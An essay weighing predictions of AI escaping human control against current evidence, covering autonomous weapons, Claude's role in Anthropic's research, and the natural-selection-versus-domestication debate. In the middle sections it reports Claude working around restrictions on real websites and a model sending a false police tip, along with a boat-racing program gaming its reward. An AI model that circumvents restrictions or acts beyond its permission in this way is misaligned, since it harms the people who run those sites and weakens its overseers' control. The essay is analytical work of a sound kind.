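In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), campaigners against these weapons say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few cases, but that such drones have not been widely deployed. Since campaigners have good reason to emphasize how far the technology has spread, this is decent evidence that humans still normally made the decision to strike in November 2026. Tuck was right that weapons were becoming more autonomous, but the Harpy had already been attacking radars without human approval for decades. The main change is that cheap drones may now be able to attack vehicles and people in the same way.

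These weapons apparently do not use the most capable AI models. Early in 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the best current systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, there is no public evidence that the Pentagon uses Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon. The military reportedly did use Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Tuck's last step requires combining very capable software with physical force, but so far armed forces seem to have used such software for planning and analysis.

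### Rules that lag behind the weapons

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules in Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, so that people can monitor and correct it. It also requires that no company be able to disable a system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. This protects soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind, but it means that the people who understand the software best cannot switch it off on their own.

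Congress may set firmer limits. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft law that would require a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, and records of how the software selected its targets. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Senate committee approved the draft in June 2026, but it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass it. However, the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

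Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to give Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to begin the command's initial operations by 1 October. The command's stated mission is to supply cheap "unmanned capabilities", a broader category than its name suggests, since it would include drones that people fly and fire themselves.

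International talks have achieved little. When the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, seven proposed formal negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The countries agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status they left open, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028.

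Russia was not the only country to resist binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. This is probably the best support for Tuck's premise that rivals won't slow down. But it concerns weapons that obey their owners, which governments could want for ordinary military reasons without intending to build anything they couldn't control.

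### Software that helps build its successor

In the self-learning software of 2016, a simple rule changed each internal number, or weight, according to the program's error on an example:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

The slope measures how much the error grows when a weight is increased slightly, so the rule nudges every weight in the direction that makes the error smaller. The engineers chose the learning rate, which sets the size of the nudge, and repeated the process millions of times. They also decided what counted as an error, so the program did not choose its own goal. They usually froze the weights before releasing the program.

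In November 2016, soon after the book came out, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. The paper describes a program that proposed designs for other programs and learned from how well they recognised images. This was a step towards self-improvement, though the program did not redesign itself.

However, programs could already do things their makers did not want. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at the AI company OpenAI, described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. They had rewarded it for scoring points instead of for finishing the race. It found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20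 per cent more than human players. It behaved this way because of the reward they had chosen, not because it wished to defy them.

By 2026 AI was already helping to improve itself. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) cites the company's filing to sell shares to the public, which reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

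Forty-five times as much code does not mean an equal increase in progress, and the 26 per cent figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But even if the true share were half as large, Claude would be doing a substantial part of the work on its successors, which is self-improvement in the ordinary sense.

Claude still does not rewrite itself unasked. Anthropic's engineers direct it and review its code, and the company says that people supervised the research Claude led. But no engineer can read 45 times as much code as in 2024 with the same attention, so the engineers presumably check much of it less thoroughly or let other software check it. Tuck's warning that people may accept a machine's decisions blindly seems to fit this situation better than his picture of a program that has escaped.

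Recent evidence also shows AI acting against its makers' wishes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

In one case in July, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site's operators marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

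That last measure shows that people could still stop the system, so this was not the loss of control Tuck warns about. The delay is more worrying, because nobody can stop an action they haven't noticed, and a more capable system could do far more in two months than send a false tip. Nothing in the report suggests that Claude wanted power or had turned against people. It behaved more like the boat, but on websites that real people depended on.

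### Natural selection or domestication?

Tuck's title implies that evolution will carry on without us, but his argument doesn't explain why evolution should favour machines that harm people. The American AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks supplied a much fuller case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Lecture slides of the same name, by Hendrycks (2024), reduce it to three steps:

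1. Evolution by natural selection produces selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.
3. Future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control and could lead to catastrophe.

The second step is the least obvious. Software goes through a rough kind of selection, but selection dominates only if it outweighs what developers want. Hendrycks expects competition to bring this about by pushing each company to hand more work to its AI, because a company that insists on checking everything falls behind.

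"Selfish" also has a technical meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand counts as selfish, even if it has no feelings about doing so.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute the inference that selection will make AI selfish. They argue that AI development looks more like domestication. Wolves survived by looking after themselves, but people bred dogs for traits they wanted, and developers can likewise select for obedience and against aggression. The more an intelligent planner directs the process, the less it resembles the blind competition that made animals selfish. Boudry and Friederich see no clear reason why even a ruthless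 market should favour selfish systems, since customers would rather buy obedient ones.

An equation from the geneticist George Price, whose work Hendrycks cites, makes the disagreement more exact. If new versions inherit their traits faithfully, then:

change in average selfishness = covariance between selfishness and number of copies ÷ average number of copies

The covariance is positive if the more selfish versions get more copies, and negative if they get fewer. Suppose one version has a selfishness of 0 and another has a selfishness of 1, so the average is 0.5. If customers make three copies of the obedient version and one of the selfish version, the average falls to 0.25. If they do the opposite, it rises to 0.75. Both sides can accept the equation, but they disagree about which version people will copy.

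Hendrycks has to assume that selfish traits help a system spread and that developers fail to weed them out. This could easily happen when a useful trait is hard to separate from a dangerous one. Customers want an agent that persists past the first obstacle, and Claude got into trouble on those websites by persisting when it should have given up. Boudry and Friederich have to assume that developers can recognise obedience, that enough of them insist on it, and that people keep control of the copying. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but it is harder to tell whether a program is obedient or only behaves well during tests.

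Domestication seems the better description of systems that people still build, sell and switch off, though it doesn't guarantee a good result. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Boudry and Friederich themselves accept Hendrycks's conclusion if superintelligent AIs ever "go feral", reproducing and competing without human direction. Tuck's "without us" describes that situation, but evolution can't explain how it would come about, because people would first have to lose control of how AIs are copied.

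Boudry also rejects Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would lead an AI to resist shutdown. He calls it weak and speculative in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he objects that it makes contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation go together. This also challenges Tuck, whose last step relies on the same argument. The website incidents give the argument a little support, because Claude treated a restriction as something to get around, and did so without an evolutionary struggle. But getting around a restriction to finish a task is very different from fighting for survival.

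The neuroinformatics researcher Christoph von der Malsburg doubts that present AI has goals in the required sense. In his interview with hpd, he defined intelligence as the successful pursuit of fixed goals in changing circumstances, and said that a squirrel or a pigeon manages this from birth while current AI does not. He sees no need to give a machine a will to survive or a claim to power, and would limit its drives as breeders have limited those of dogs and horses. He is probably right that Claude has no inborn drives like a squirrel's. But the boat program had none either, and a capable enough system can do damage while pursuing a goal that lasts only as long as its task.

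### From "might" to "will"

Many AI researchers take the danger seriously without necessarily predicting it. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the Bostrom argument that Boudry rejects. The least concerned experts tended to know least about such ideas. That weakens their reassurance somewhat, though people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it.

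Field's 78 per cent is a share of experts, not a probability of disaster. The best-known survey to ask for probabilities is a little older. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, the median respondent gave a 5 or 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Nobody can check such numbers against past extinctions, and AI has advanced a great deal since the survey. They are still a useful record of what researchers believed, and the typical respondent thought humanity would probably survive.

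Some prominent people are more worried. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Von der Malsburg is far less worried. He told hpd that a fully intelligent AI would realise that its existence depended on a world economy run by people, so it would not destroy them on purpose and would probably be clever enough not to do so by accident. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI would wipe people out next year, but it is much weaker if the AI could wait until robots can run the power stations and chip factories.

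A few specialists come close to Tuck's certainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longtime American researchers on AI risk, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They are far more pessimistic than most of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, but even their prediction depends on someone building such a system, and they wrote the book to persuade governments to prevent that.
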